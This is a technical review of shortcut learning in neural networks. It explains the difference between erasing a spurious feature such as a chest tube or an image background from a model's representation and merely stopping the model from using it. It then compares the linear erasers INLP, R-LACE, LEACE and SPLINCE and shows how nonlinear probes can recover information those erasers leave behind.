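# Erasing a spurious feature from a model's representation, or only stopping the model from using it

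## Holding information about an artifact and using it

A spurious correlation is an association between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not a legitimate basis for prediction. For example, a neural network meant to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on a chest radiograph may instead detect the tube that doctors insert to treat it, because the two often appear together. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and they call the feature, here the tube, a spurious feature or an artifact.

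Engineers can correct a shortcut in a model in two ways. Erasure changes the model's representation of the image so that nobody can tell from it whether the image showed a tube. Use removal leaves the representation alone and changes the model so that its prediction no longer depends on the tube. A model can pass a test for one and fail a test for the other.

### Representation, head and probe

For an input X, the activations at a chosen layer of a network form a vector h, the representation, which often has several hundred coordinates. The head, often a single linear layer that takes a weighted sum of these coordinates, predicts the task label Y from h. Researchers test whether h also carries the artifact Z by freezing the network and training a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict Z from h. If the probe beats a constant guess on new examples, Z is decodable by that kind of probe.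 A claim that Z is or isn't decodable should name the kind of probe, because a linear probe can fail where a small neural network succeeds.

Average test accuracy often fails to reveal shortcuts, because most test examples usually follow the same association as the training data. To address this, researchers commonly split the examples by label and artifact, which gives four groups when both are binary, and report accuracy for the group where it is lowest. Medical studies more often report AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Chance performance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

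### Waterbirds and CANDID-PTX

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced the Waterbirds benchmark in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is the type of bird, waterbird or landbird, and the artifact is the background. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The validation and test sets, which hold 1,199 and 5,794 images according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds.

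A rule that used only the background would correctly classify 95% of images distributed like the training set, but it would misclassify every image in two of the four groups. For a standard image network trained in the ordinary way, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% in the worst group, although the network fitted the training images of every group perfectly. Worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% with a strong penalty on the weights and was 6.7% after a single pass through the data, while average accuracy stayed above 93%. How much the network relies on the background therefore varies considerably with how it is trained. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that the benchmark wrongly labels three landbird species as waterbirds. Because of these errors, small differences in worst-group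 accuracy may partly reflect the labelling.

CANDID-PTX is a set of 19,237 chest radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, on which experts outlined pneumothoraces and chest tubes. Pneumothorax appears in 3,196 images, a tube in 1,423 and both in 1,253, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). Pneumothorax is present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The rule "tube means pneumothorax" would be right on 89% of all images but would miss all 1,943 pneumothorax cases without a tube. Its AUROC would be only about 0.69, because it gives those cases the same score as nearly all the negative images.

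A detector is most useful for patients without a chest drain. Patients with a drain are already being treated, as Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their classifier, trained on another large radiograph collection, reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites these figures alongside similar findings on a further collection.

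Newer models show the same pattern. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, trained linear heads on eight large pretrained image encoders and looked at the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces. The best encoder found 96.7% of them when a tube was present. Without a tube, no encoder did better than guessing, and retraining the whole network raised the best result only to 72.0%. It seems unlikely that the cases with tubes were simply easier, since the comparison covers only small pneumothoraces, and the model that outlined them best did slightly worse on images with a tube (an overlap score of 0.248, against 0.308 without).

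The drain shortcut can also look like sex bias. Pneumothorax classifiers perform unequally on men and women, and *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traces much of that gap to chest drains. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the data by drain presence.

### A model with two coordinates

Suppose the representation has just two coordinates, h = (c, a). The core feature c measures how clearly the edge of a collapsed lung shows, and a is 1 if the image contains a tube and 0 if it does not. A linear head computes the score

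s = w₁c + w₂a + b.

If training has produced w₂ = 2, a tube adds 2 to the score of any image. Setting w₂ to zero stops the model from using the artifact, so the same lung gets the same score with or without a tube, but a probe can still read the tube from the second coordinate without error. Setting the coordinate itself to zero, so that h becomes (c, 0), removes the tube information from the representation. The old weight of 2 then multiplies zero, and a new head trained on this representation cannot use the tube either.

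Deletion removes all information about the tube only if c contains none. In CANDID-PTX c must contain some, because images that show a collapsed lung are far more likely to show a tube. If c identified pneumothorax perfectly, ranking images by c alone would predict the tube with an AUROC of about 0.89. He and colleagues call this imputation, meaning a guess about the artifact that anyone who knows the label can make without seeing the image.

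Real networks also seldom give an artifact its own coordinate. If the layer held (c + a, a), the tube would still affect the score through the first coordinate even if the second had zero weight. To ignore the tube, the head would have to subtract the second coordinate from the first, since (c + a) − a = c. Whether a model uses an artifact depends on how its score changes when the artifact changes, which a single weight may not show.

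Presence and use can combine in four ways:

| | Prediction depends on the artifact | Prediction does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe decodes the artifact** | An ordinary shortcut, as in a standard Waterbirds classifier | A model after use removal, or one that stores the artifact incidentally |
| **Probe does not decode it** | The artifact sits in a form that the probe misses and later layers read | Successful erasure, or a network that never registered the artifact |

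The lower left cell is possible because every probe has limits, so h can contain information about the artifact even when the artifact is "not decodable". For example, two coordinates might each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, with a tube present exactly when their signs agree. No weighted sum of the two predicts the tube better than a guess, yet a head with one hidden layer can learn to compare the signs. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes trained networks in which a concept moves into a nonlinear code of this general kind and stays in use while a linear probe fails to detect it. The paper's example for the upper right cell is a résumé screener that may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it.

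### What probing experiments found

For some years researchers took a successful probe as a sign that the model relied on the information the probe recovered. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained sentence encoders on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe still recovered tense with around 80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did about equally well on encoders trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors. When the vectors started out random instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%, still above guessing. In a synthetic task, Ravichander and colleagues inserted a letter into half of the strings at random, and a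 probe detected it well above chance even though it had no bearing on the answer. Larger representations held more of this incidental information than smaller ones.

A probe alone therefore cannot separate the two cells in the upper row of the table. Amnesic probing attempts to separate them by removing the property from the representation, passing the altered vector to the rest of the model, and checking whether performance on the main task drops. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to the language model BERT, whose main task is to predict words. A linear probe detected the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy and the ends with 83%, where always guessing the more common answer gives about 59%. Removing either property did not make word prediction worse (94.0% before, 94.2% and 94.3% after). When the words to be predicted were hidden from the model,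 accuracy fell by 0.8 and 1.5 points. Removing fine-grained parts of speech, which were about as decodable as phrase boundaries, cut word prediction from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy showed no significant correlation with importance for the task.

BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but far less than the first figures suggested. The original removal method deleted several hundred directions from the representation. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that, for two of three properties, deleting equally many random directions did more harm than the targeted deletion. With LEACE, a more precise linear method, word prediction fell only to 71% after removal of parts of speech, against 94% for the random control. Excessive deletion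 is less of a concern for the phrase-boundary result, because it would have caused damage and there was almost none. However, the deletion was linear, so the model could still have been using a nonlinear trace of the boundaries.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites similar results from tests of clinical models. The models often encoded a patient's age or sex, but this did not always cause unfair predictions.

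Decodability can sometimes indicate how much a model uses an artifact, however. In *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, Xu and Plataniotis (2026) measured both decodability and use in models that infer emotions from brain recordings, where the artifact is the particular video the person watched. On a dataset with nine emotions, a probe identified the video at about seven times chance in one encoder, whose classifier lost only 2 points of accuracy on unseen videos. In another encoder, the probe reached about fifteen times chance, and the classifier lost 44 points. Within each dataset, the encoders with the more decodable artifact also lost more accuracy, but with at most three encoders per dataset, this is only a hint.

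### Three formal targets

Full erasure requires the representation h to be statistically independent of the artifact Z, written h ⊥ Z. The distribution of h is then the same for images with and without a tube, so no predictor, linear or nonlinear, can predict the tube from h better than a guess based on the base rate. Many practical methods aim for a weaker condition called linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor does better than a constant guess. For a binary artifact, this holds exactly when the average representation is the same with and without the artifact.

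If the representation h is independent of the artifact Z, so is anything the head computes from h. In CANDID-PTX, this rules out a perfect classifier, because its predictions would be positive for 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of the others. A perfect classifier can meet the statistical target for only stopping the model from using the artifact, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, which means that among images with the same label Y, the prediction f(X) has the same distribution with and without the artifact. If the aim is privacy, stopping use is not enough. A hospital that shares representations may need to hide that a patient once had a tube, and the recipients can train their own probes to detect it.

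A representation h that is fully independent of the artifact may still depend on it within each label. He and colleagues give a small example in which the label and the artifact are two independent fair coin flips and h records only whether they agree. The representation alone doesn't help predict the artifact, but the representation and the label together determine it. Conditional leakage is the information h provides about the artifact among examples that share a label.

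Counterfactual invariance is closest to the everyday meaning of "the model does not use it". Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write X(z) for the input as it would have been if the artifact had taken the value z and all else had stayed fixed. A predictor is invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. For Waterbirds one can check this directly by pasting the same bird onto the other background. Most datasets contain only one version of each input, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what an invariant predictor must look like in ordinary data. The answer depends on what causes what:

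- If the label causes the input, as a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the text of the review, an invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.
- If the input causes the label, as the text of a product review earns it "helpful" votes, and label and artifact are associated only through a hidden common cause, the condition is f(X) ⊥ Z.
- If the input causes the label and the association comes only from the way examples entered the dataset, the condition is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, provided that the part of the input untouched by the artifact would otherwise suffice to estimate the label.

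The conditional and unconditional versions are generally incompatible, and imposing the wrong one may fail to produce invariance or may discard more information than necessary. Waterbirds calls for the conditional version, since the type of bird determines how the bird looks. For data of this kind, the best invariant predictor on the training set remains the best one when the link between label and artifact changes strength, as long as the causal relations and the frequency of each label stay the same.

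Meeting the right condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. The condition only constrains the distribution of scores, whereas invariance requires each input's score to stay the same when the artifact changes. For example, changing the background could raise the scores of half the birds and lower those of the other half without changing the distribution. The artifact can also have a causal effect that doesn't appear as dependence in the data, for instance when the training data lack some values of the artifact or when an unrecorded variable influences both the artifact and the rest of the input.

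The chest tube fits this scheme less well than the painted-in lake. A tube is a treatment, so the disease helps to cause the artifact, and the tube drains air and shrinks the pneumothorax. In Li and colleagues' data, a tube was present with 76.8% of the smallest pneumothoraces and 70.9% of the largest. A classifier that did not use tubes but gave larger pneumothoraces higher scores would therefore slightly violate f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, because its scores would be statistically dependent on the tube among positive cases. For radiographs, the useful counterfactual is probably the same image with the tube edited out and the lung unchanged, since a patient who never had the tube would have a different lung.

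## Linear erasure: INLP, R-LACE and LEACE

A real layer seldom has a separate tube coordinate to set to zero, so an eraser has to find the directions that carry the artifact and remove them while losing as little else as possible. INLP, R-LACE and LEACE do this for information that a linear predictor can recover. Engineers fit them after training, using representations from a frozen network and labels showing which images contain the artifact. The result is a fixed matrix, sometimes with a constant shift, that is applied between the layer and the head and works on new images without tube labels.

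### INLP

Ravfogel introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) with several co-authors: Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, started from the fact that a linear probe for a binary artifact computes a weighted sum w·h and therefore responds only to the component of h along w. The vectors for which w·h = 0 make up the probe's null space. Replacing h by

h − w(w·h)/(w·w)

moves it to the nearest point of that space, where this particular probe is useless. Other directions may still carry the artifact, so the procedure repeats:

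1. Train a linear classifier to predict the artifact from the current representations.
2. Project the representations onto the classifier's null space.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations, and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common value, and combine all the projections into one matrix.

Each round removes one dimension if the artifact is binary. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender from GloVe (a standard set of word vectors, one per word) and 300 rounds for BERT's representations of short biographies. A linear classifier distinguished the GloVe vectors of male-associated words from those of female-associated words with 100% accuracy before the procedure and 49.3% after.

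"Null It Out", the paper that introduced INLP, corrects a deep classifier by freezing the network, inserting the projection before the last layer and retraining only that layer. It tests this on 393,423 biographies, where the classifier must predict which of 28 professions a person has and gender is the spurious feature. Accuracy with BERT fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell by about half, from 0.184 to 0.095.

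INLP usually deletes more than it needs to, because the direction that best predicts the artifact is generally not the one that must be removed to hide it. Suppose the layer holds h = (c, c + a), where the core feature c and the artifact a are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The best probe subtracts the first coordinate from the second, which recovers a exactly. Projecting onto the probe's null space leaves c + a/2 in both coordinates. A threshold on that value still predicts a correctly in three cases out of four, so INLP needs a second round, which deletes the only remaining dimension and c with it. Setting the second coordinate to zero would have hidden the artifact and kept c, since c alone gives no information about a.

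Extra rounds also change the representation in ways unrelated to the artifact. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that every projection shortens the vectors, which shrink towards zero if the rounds continue. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the 35 rounds on word vectors with a single projection that removes the difference between the two group averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did and preserved more of each word's original neighbours. INLP did better on one test of gendered associations, but most of its effects appeared after gender was already hidden from linear classifiers, so it seems unlikely that the later rounds were removing subtler traces of gender.

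### R-LACE

R-LACE, short for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, fixes the number of dimensions to delete in advance and searches for the best ones. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set this up as a game between a linear predictor with weights θ and an orthogonal projection P that deletes k dimensions:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(Zₙ, θ·Phₙ).

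R-LACE chooses the predictor's weights to minimize the error in predicting the artifact Z, and the projection to maximize it. For squared error, the exact solution is to delete one direction from the representation h, given by the covariance between h and Z. No linear predictor then has a lower error than a constant. INLP generally misses this solution because its first step deletes the best predictor's direction instead.

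No such formula is known for logistic regression, the usual choice for a yes-or-no artifact. Searching over projections directly is hard because they do not form a convex set: the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger convex set, the Fantope, which contains all symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. The algorithm alternates between small steps:

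1. Hold P fixed and adjust θ to predict the artifact better.
2. Hold θ fixed and adjust P to make the prediction worse.
3. Move P back to the nearest matrix in the Fantope.

These alternating steps are not guaranteed to converge, and in the experiments the objective oscillated. In the word-vector runs, Ravfogel and colleagues paused training after every 1,000 batches, froze P, trained a new classifier to convergence and recorded its loss. They kept the P whose classifier had the highest loss. A final step turns this matrix into a true projection that removes exactly k dimensions.

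On frozen BERT representations of the biographies, deleting one dimension with R-LACE cut the accuracy of a linear gender probe from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the majority gender. Profession accuracy went from 79.1% to 78.9%. One round of INLP left the gender probe at 99.0%. After 100 rounds the probe was at 53.2%, but profession accuracy had dropped to 71.9%. When BERT had first been fine-tuned on the profession task, however, even 100 rounds of INLP only lowered profession accuracy from 85.1% to 85.0%. Deleting more dimensions than necessary seems to be much more harmful in a general-purpose representation than in one already specialised for the task.

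*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) treats INLP's repeated probing and projecting as another way to play the same game between a predictor and an eraser.

### The condition for linear guardedness

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when an eraser has succeeded. Their version of linear guardedness measures predictors by expected loss and covers every convex loss function, including squared error and the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression. Their theorem is that the following three statements are equivalent:

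- The representation h linearly guards the artifact Z.
- The average of h is the same in every artifact group.
- Every coordinate of h has zero covariance with Z, written Cov(h, Z) = 0.

For a binary artifact coded as 0 and 1, let δ be the average representation of images with a tube minus the average for images without one, and let p be the share of images with a tube. Then Cov(h, Z) = p(1 − p)δ, so the last two statements are both equivalent to δ = 0.

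One half of the proof replaces each image's representation with the average of its group. For a linear predictor and a convex loss, this cannot raise the expected loss. If the groups share an average, every image now has the same vector, so the predictor's output is constant. No linear predictor can therefore beat the best constant. The other half starts from the best constant guess under cross-entropy loss. There, the slope of the loss with respect to the predictor's weights is proportional to δ, so if δ is not zero, a small change in the weights lowers the loss.

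The theorem explains why R-LACE needed to remove only one dimension for gender. Any linear map that sends δ to zero guards a binary artifact, no matter how many directions a probe could have used to detect it before. For an artifact with k categories, at most k − 1 dimensions need to be removed. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the amnesic-probing experiment on BERT with 18 parts of speech, their method removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a probe was still more accurate than always guessing the most common part of speech.

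### The LEACE map

Many maps send δ to zero, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the representation least. With μ the average of h and Σ its covariance matrix, the map is

r(h) = h − W⁺ΠW(h − μ).

Here W = Σ^(−1/2) is the whitening transformation, which rescales the representation so that all directions have variance 1 and no two are correlated. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with the artifact after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse is used instead. The map centres h, whitens it, picks out the part that covaries with the artifact, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it.

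For a binary artifact the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The vector Σ⁻¹δ holds, up to scale, the weights of the best least-squares probe for the artifact. LEACE therefore computes the probe's score for each image and subtracts a matching multiple of δ. INLP uses the probe's direction both for measuring and for subtracting, and a projection that removes the mean difference uses δ for both. In the example h = (c, c + a), the best probe computes a, and δ lies along the second coordinate, so LEACE subtracts a from that coordinate alone:

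| Method | Result for h = (c, c + a) | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (c + a/2, c + a/2), artifact still decodable | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 |
| Best orthogonal projection of rank 1 (R-LACE's target) | (c, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (c, c) | 1 |

Belrose and colleagues use the same numbers to show that an orthogonal projection, which INLP and R-LACE use, does not generally erase a feature with the least change to the representation. The second coordinate contains the core feature as well as the artifact, and LEACE keeps the core part, which it can reconstruct from the first coordinate. Whitening brings such correlations between coordinates into the calculation.

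Among all affine maps that guard the artifact, LEACE changes the representations least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new. This holds however one weights the directions in that distance, so an engineer doesn't need to know which directions the rest of the network is most sensitive to.

When the artifact has its own coordinate and is unrelated to the label, LEACE gives the answer one would hope for. Let h = (c, a), where c = Y + unit noise, a = Z, and the task label Y and artifact Z are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then:

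- The average of h is (0, 0). The variance of c is 2 (1 from the label and 1 from the noise), the variance of a is 1, and the two are uncorrelated.
- Cov(h, Z) = (0, 1), because c has no relation to the artifact.
- Whitening divides c by √2 and leaves a unchanged, so the direction to remove is still (0, 1).
- LEACE subtracts (0, a) and returns (c, 0).

If the noise is normally distributed, the sign of c gives the right label 84% of the time both before and after erasure. Even nonlinear classifiers can't recover the artifact from c, because c is fully independent of it. INLP and R-LACE give the same result here. These results depend on Y and Z being independent, which is not true of chest tubes or the Waterbirds training set.

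LEACE needs only averages and covariances, which take one pass through the data to compute. On the biographies, it was about a hundred times faster than R-LACE, and it was the only one of the three methods to reduce a gender probe's accuracy to chance with a small edit to the representation.

### Erasure at every layer

Even if no linear classifier can detect the artifact at one layer, one may be able to detect it at a later layer. In the earlier example of two coordinates whose signs agree exactly when a tube is present, the averages with and without a tube are equal, so LEACE would change nothing. The next layer can compute whether the signs agree and store the result in a single coordinate, where any linear head can use it.

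Concept scrubbing, which Belrose and colleagues introduced with LEACE, erases a concept at every layer of a network. It fits LEACE at the first layer, applies it, passes the edited representations to the second layer, fits a new eraser there, and continues to the last layer. It works in this order because an edit at one layer changes the inputs to all later layers, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited network may miss some of the information.

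Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from seven language models and measured how well the models still predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). LLaMA 7B went from 0.69 to 1.73, and Pythia 12B from 0.62 to 3.20. Deleting the same number of random directions left LLaMA at 0.69 and Pythia at 0.63, so removing directions does not by itself explain the damage. An orthogonal method that ignores correlations between features did more harm, raising LLaMA to 3.24 and Pythia to 4.69.

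Even so, these figures probably overstate how much the models depend on parts of speech. A predictor that uses only token frequencies would need 2.66 bits on the Pythia data, and the scrubbed Pythia 12B did worse than that. A model that had lost only some grammatical information could still predict from those frequencies. It seems more likely that editing every layer produces internal states quite unlike those in training. Oblique projections such as LEACE's can also lengthen vectors, and in early experiments the activations of some models grew without limit. Belrose and colleagues solved this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal eraser wherever the total variance would otherwise have increased. The blend still guards the artifact, since any mixture of two guarding maps does.

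They also suggest keeping the erasers in place during training, but leave open whether the network would then learn to encode the artifact in a purely nonlinear form, which the erasers would not remove.

### Oracle LEACE

A smaller edit than LEACE's is possible if the artifact's value is known for every example. The research group EleutherAI describes this variant, Oracle LEACE, in a blog post. For a binary artifact coded as 0 and 1, it shifts each representation by a fixed amount that depends on the group:

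h′ = h − (Z − p)δ.

If half the images contain a tube, the method subtracts δ/2 from the representations of those images and adds δ/2 to the others. The two groups then have the same average, so the result is linearly guarded. But because the shift depends on whether an image contains a tube, it can introduce a pattern that a nonlinear classifier can use to detect the tube.

For example, suppose half the images have a tube, and h is a single number that equals 1 for 60% of images with a tube and 40% of images without one, and 0 otherwise. The best guess from h about whether an image has a tube is right 60% of the time. The group averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 from h for images with a tube and adds 0.1 for the rest. Both averages are now 0.5, and no linear predictor of the tube does better than a constant under a convex loss. However, h is now −0.1 or 0.9 for images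 with a tube and 0.1 or 1.1 for images without one, so a lookup table can identify the tube every time.

In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that deep networks trained from scratch on such data often extracted the concept better than those trained on the original data. The group recommends Oracle LEACE mainly for experiments on frozen models, which can't adapt to these marks. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information about the artifact, because its output depends only on h.

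### SPLINCE

LEACE minimises the distance the representation moves, without regard to whether the lost part was useful for the task. If the probe's score for the tube also correlates with pneumothorax, subtracting it changes the covariance between the representation and the diagnosis. SPLINCE is a linear eraser designed to prevent this. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, impose two conditions on the edited representation r(h):

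Cov(r(h), Z) = 0 and Cov(r(h), Y) = Cov(h, Y).

SPLINCE changes the representation least among the maps that meet both conditions. Like LEACE, it is an oblique projection. The two conditions conflict if the artifact and the label covary with h along exactly the same direction, since no map can both delete and preserve a direction.

Whether the choice of eraser affects the final predictions depends partly on whether the head is retrained. Holstege and colleagues prove that erasers with the same kernel (the set of vectors a linear map sends to zero) lead to the same predictions once an unregularised linear head is retrained on their output. This is because an invertible linear map turns one eraser's output into the other's, and the new head's weights can include that map. In the earlier example, an orthogonal projection returned (c, 0) and LEACE returned (c, c). A head on the first computes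 w₁c and a head on the second computes (w₁ + w₂)c, so both can produce the same scores.

For a binary artifact, LEACE, SPLINCE and the projection that removes the mean difference all have the same kernel, the multiples of δ. Erasing the background from Waterbirds features and then fitting a new last layer without a weight penalty therefore gives the same classifier with all three. The refinements in LEACE and SPLINCE matter when the old head stays in place, when frozen layers follow the edit, or when the new head has a weight penalty. For instance, if the penalty is on squared weights, a total weight of 1 on c incurs a penalty of 1 when c occupies one coordinate, but ½ when the head can split the weight between two coordinates.

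### Limits of the guarantee

LEACE makes the covariance zero on the data used to fit it. On new data from the same source, the covariance will be close to zero but rarely exactly zero. R-LACE also generalised imperfectly to held-out biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in the INLP paper that their method assumes a large training sample from the same distribution as the test data.

Waterbirds violates that assumption by design. Suppose the type of bird shifts the average representation by u and the background shifts it by v. In the training set, most water backgrounds come with waterbirds, so the averages for the two backgrounds differ by v plus most of u, and LEACE deletes that combined direction. In the test set, both backgrounds have the same mix of birds, so the averages differ by v alone. The eraser does not send v to zero unless u and v are parallel, so even if it fits the training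 set perfectly, a new linear probe could still read the background from the erased test representations.

Guarding a feature over a whole dataset also allows conditional leakage. For example, gender may be undetectable across all biographies but still detectable among those of nurses. To reduce this leakage, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each INLP probe on examples from a single, randomly chosen profession. A task-conditional version of LEACE has a similar purpose.

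Linear erasure's guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. After INLP, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from the word vectors with 85% accuracy. LEACE also leaves information that nonlinear classifiers can recover, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses it only as the first stage of a stronger erasure method.

### Biased decisions from a guarded representation

Even when a representation is linearly guarded, a linear head's decisions can depend on the artifact. Guardedness makes the average score equal across artifact groups, but each decision depends on whether an individual score is above a threshold. Suppose that scores for images with a tube are +3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, and scores for images without a tube are −3 a quarter of the time and +1 otherwise. Both averages are zero, so linear guardedness holds. But a head that predicts pneumothorax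 for every score above zero would do so for 25% of the images with a tube and 75% of those without.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, prove that a head with two classes cannot leak the artifact under the stricter condition that the representation is guarded against linear classifiers that give only a yes-or-no answer with fixed confidence. A probe that reads the head's decision is a classifier of this kind, so the guarding applies to it too. They also prove that if the artifact is present in half the examples and no linear classifier's accuracy beats a guess by more than ε, the distributions of a binary head's decisions with and without the artifact differ by at most 4ε in total. Anyone relying on a linear eraser should therefore check the best linear probe's accuracy as well as its loss, because a probe that always gives the correct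 answer a probability of 50.1% has perfect accuracy but almost the same loss as a coin flip.

This protection does not extend to heads with more than two classes. In the earlier example, the signs of two coordinates agree exactly when a tube is present. A four-class head can give each class a weight vector pointing into a different quadrant, (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and pick the class with the highest score. The chosen class identifies the quadrant, which determines whether there is a tube. Each score is a linear function of h and has the same average with and without a tube, but taking the largest is nonlinear. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that such a head exists whenever linear boundaries divide the representation into regions within which the artifact is constant.

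They tested this on the biographies after removing gender with R-LACE. Heads with 4 to 8 classes, trained to reveal gender through their choice of class, recovered almost all of the gender information. That result shows how much a head can leak, but an ordinary profession classifier isn't trained to reveal gender. With two classes, real profession classifiers leaked much less than heads trained to leak.

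There is some evidence of bias in a head trained only for its task. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the biographies, the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the 28-class head on the erased representation raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 0.158. Because the gap compares men and women within each profession, conditional leakage could explain the increase, but so could the multiclass effect, and the experiment does not separate the two.

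## Recovery by nonlinear readers, and nonlinear erasure

### Equal averages, different spreads

After linear erasure, the representations of images with and without the artifact have the same average but can still differ in how widely they spread around it, and a nonlinear classifier can detect this difference.

For example, suppose half the images show a tube and the representation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, both normally distributed around zero. The variances of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 4 in images with a tube, and 4 and 1 in images without one. Any weighted sum of the coordinates is symmetric around zero in both groups, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. LEACE would change nothing, because both groups already have the same averages. But a classifier that predicts a tube whenever x₂² exceeds x₁² is right with probability (2/π)·arctan 2, or about 70%, and no other rule does better.

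A single network layer can turn this difference in spread back into a difference in averages. Many networks use ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), four of these units can compute |x₁| and |x₂|. The value |x₂| − |x₁| averages about +0.8 with a tube and −0.8 without one, so a linear head on the next layer can apply the 70% rule.

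ReLU layers also produce nonlinear codes for an artifact when nothing in training pushes them to hide it. Fel and colleagues consider a unit that receives the sum of a core signal a and an artifact signal b. The part of its output that flips sign with b is

½(b + m), with m = ½(|a + b| − |a − b|).

The size of m is the smaller of |a| and |b|, and m is positive when a and b have the same sign and negative when they don't. If a and b are independent and symmetric around zero, m is uncorrelated with b, so a linear eraser removes the b in this expression and leaves m. Anyone who can read both a and m can then infer the sign of b, as in the earlier example of two coordinates whose signs agree when a tube is present. In a small network that Fel and colleagues built, a neural-network probe explained 98% of the artifact's variance right after the first linear erasure.

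### Recovery after LEACE

The same thing happens in a large vision model. Fel and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird during training, and applied LEACE at the ninth block of DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder, while the whole network continued training. At that block, the direction that originally detected the background dropped to an AUROC of 0.44, and a newly fitted linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two more layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

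LEACE equalised the averages for land and water backgrounds, but the covariance matrices of the two groups still had different principal directions. The difference was large enough for a nonlinear probe to reach 0.84 using only the top two principal components of the representation. INLP and a single projection left the same gap between linear and nonlinear probes. At the network's final layer, however, these erasers also prevented the nonlinear probe from recovering the background, so the result at block 9 does not hold at every depth.

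He and colleagues tested many more attributes on frozen encoders, using CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces with labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". They formed 85 pairs of attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task label and the other as the information to erase, and repeated the test on four encoders. They fitted LEACE on one set of people, trained classifiers to recover the erased attribute on a second set, and tested them on a third. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new people, the average AUROC was between 0.538 and 0.554 for linear classifiers, depending on the encoder, and between 0.863 and 0.903 for small neural networks.

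Most of these attributes are only weakly associated with their task labels, so the neural networks can't have predicted them well by guessing from the label. He and colleagues checked this directly by comparing only images with the same task label. In that comparison, LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the networks' original advantage over chance.

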